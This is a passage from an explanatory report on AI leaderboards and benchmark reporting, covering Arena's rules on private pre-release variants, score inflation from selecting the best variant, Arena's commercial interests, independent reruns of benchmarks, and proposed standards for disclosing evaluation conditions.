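Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model before its release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also provide for a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped receiving votes, while the official list named only 47. Providers can no longer stop testing of a public model once it has begun.

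The rules still let providers test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. They set no fixed limit on the number of variants, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of those that are never released. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, suggesting three variants at a time, and for those scores to be published. Pre-release testing is widespread. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

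The boards for image questions are affected too, as Meta's 16 variants show. A board for questions about PDF files that users upload opened in March 2026. Luck matters more on boards with fewer votes. With 1,000 votes, the minimum under the current rules, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high.

Arena's video boards rank models that generate or edit video, so they can't replace WorldSense or Video-MME, which test whether a model understands video. Singh and colleagues didn't count private variants on the video boards, but if providers tested several there and published the best, their scores would be inflated in the same way.

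Arena also has a growing commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It sells detailed evaluations to model developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These sales don't show that customers receive better ranks. Outsiders can check the ranking calculation because Arena publishes its code and a portion of its votes, but they can't check the votes it withholds.

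### Independent reruns and standards for reporting

An independent rerun can show whether a developer's score depends on the developer's own methods. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of adapting the test to improve its result, though he allows that the changes might be justified.

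A lower score in an outsider's rerun shows that the original score can't be compared with others obtained under different conditions. It doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the outsider may have used worse settings. The same is true of the two conflicting Daily-Omni scores for Qwen3-Omni.

Rerunning a benchmark is easier with open models, because anyone can keep the same weights. With closed models, a tester needs the exact version and has to finish before the provider changes or retires it. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

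Models' replies are rarely published, though outsiders could regrade them without rerunning the models. For OCRBench v2, Stanford's AIMS database has replies from only one model, InternVL2.5-26B, to 9,868 questions. It has no grades for the individual replies, so a researcher would have to score them again.

A useful report would give the exact model version, the date and the person or company that ran each test, including the tests of rival models. Developers would also have to disclose how many variants they tried and every benchmark they ran, including those with poor results, so that readers could see any selection. They could publish the list of benchmarks and rivals before the final run, so that nobody could drop a test after seeing the score. This would take little effort, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer's count of private variants unless a leaderboard published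 its own record.
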